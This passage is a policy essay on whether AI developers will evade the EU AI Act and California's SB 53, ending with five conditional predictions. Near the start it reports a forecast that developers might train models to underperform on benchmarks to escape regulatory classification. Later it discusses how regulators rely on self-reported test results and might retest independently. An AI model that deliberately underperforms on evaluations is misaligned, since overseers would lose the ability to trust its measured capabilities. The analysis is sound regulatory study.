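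The failed prediction is the most informative result. Yew and colleagues reasoned that a developer might choose benchmarks on which its model did badly, or train the model to underperform, so that regulators would not classify it as a systemic risk. They recognised that researchers also have reasons to oversell their models. So far the wish to impress customers has been stronger, as Meta's leaderboard score for Llama 4 showed. The closest case to what they described is OpenAI's defence of its GPT-5.3-Codex release, but OpenAI relied on the lack of a good test rather than on a low score, and the defence concerned its own framework.

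Firms have had little time to behave as the forecast predicts. The Commission gained its powers to enforce the duties on general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026. EU legislators also postponed the rules for high-risk systems from that month to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The forecast deliberately left out lobbying and other ways to influence the rules. That omission matters because a 16-month delay suspends a duty for every firm at once, which a veneer of compliance cannot do.

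The forecast would be hard to score even with more time, because it gives no dates or probabilities. It also relies on precedents chosen because somebody had tried to avoid a rule, which show what firms will try but not whether it will work. Some of those attempts failed. Google argued that an Illinois privacy law did not reach work done on servers elsewhere, and the court refused to dismiss the case. Several companies claimed that their profitable work fell under American patent law's exemption for experiments, and they lost.

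Whether the Act covers unreleased models is also still an open question. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act.

### What is different about AI

Only a few companies develop the most capable models, so the Commission can examine each one individually, whereas a tax authority may face tens of thousands of users of avoidance schemes. This makes it harder for a developer to go unnoticed, even though the EU unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). But a company that regulators cannot replace can also bargain with them. The EU's cybersecurity agency could test Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, only after Brussels had negotiated access (The New Indian Express, 2026,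 *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*). In this respect, AI developers are more like the states in arms talks than like taxpayers, so one should expect less quiet avoidance by many small users and more negotiated exceptions.

AI products also change from month to month, which makes evasion faster. People seem to get round a rule sooner when they can quickly change what it measures. Seven years after the Washington treaty, Japan began building a carrier too small to meet the treaty's definition, while Nvidia was defending the A800 within three months of the 2022 chip rule. A developer can rewrite a safety framework in a day. Automated searches like those in SocioHack could speed up evasion further. Frequent releases also give critics more chances to notice a problem, because SB 53 requires a report for each new model.

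Regulators depend heavily on developers for information, which makes evasion easier to hide. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post. Campaigners and researchers point out in an open letter that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, including their compute use and test results (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected.

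The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and opened a channel for whistleblowers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). These powers should make concealment riskier, but the Commission has barely begun to use them.

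Some developers ask for stricter rules. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it became law, and in August 2026 OpenAI called for the law to be strengthened. A company that wants a rule has less reason to evade it and may report rivals that do. But it may also want a rule that is easy to follow. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies use safety research to steer governments towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. For example, Anthropic said in 2024 that the science of testing models was too young for California to legislate very prescriptively. The paper does not claim that the research is useless or insincere, and Anthropic's point may well have been correct. Industry support makes open conflict over a rule less likely, but the rule may also achieve less, like the easy treaties that Downs and colleagues describe.

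### Five conditional predictions

The percentages below are judgements, not calculations.

1. If a government limits chips by published specifications and allows sales below them, a maker will offer a chip designed to fit within 12 months (90 per cent). Nvidia and AMD did so after 2022, and five navies built cruisers up to the Washington treaty's limit. A year without such a chip, although buyers wanted one, would count against this.

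2. If the EU's high-risk rules take effect in December 2027 as planned, a regulator or independent study will show by the end of 2029 that several firms escaped them by changing how they described a system or a person's role in its decisions (80 per cent). Most employers that answered a survey about New York's hiring law said it did not cover them, and the orphan subsidiary worked in a similar way. A large study that examined firms' reasons and found nearly all of them sound would count against this.

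3. If the compute thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations stay in place, no good public evidence will emerge by the end of 2029 that a developer held a model just below one to avoid duties (65 per cent). The window tax and British house sales suggest the opposite, but crossing those thresholds was expensive. A tenth window cost more than 1 per cent of an average income. Yew and colleagues cite estimates of up to €400,000 for making some AI systems comply, which is about a tenth of 1 per cent of the yearly revenue at which SB 53's main duties begin. An audit or internal document showing that a developer had cut a training run short for this reason would prove the prediction wrong.

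4. If SB 53 still lets developers rewrite their own frameworks, then by the end of 2028 they will have published more revisions that weaken a promise than courts will have found breaches (75 per cent). Anthropic relaxed a security rule before it had to meet it, and Japan redesigned its whaling programme after losing in court. More findings of breach than weakening revisions would count against this.

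5. If a regulator starts to repeat developers' safety tests without notice, or to draw its own samples from their records, the results will be clearly worse than the developers' own for at least one large company in the first year (70 per cent). This happened to factories in Gujarat and to diesel cars on the road, and Anthropic found a fourth incident only after gathering more records for METR. The confidence is lower than for chips because those factories and car makers had more to hide than an AI developer necessarily does. Close agreement at every company tested would count against the prediction, provided that the regulator had chosen the tests itself.
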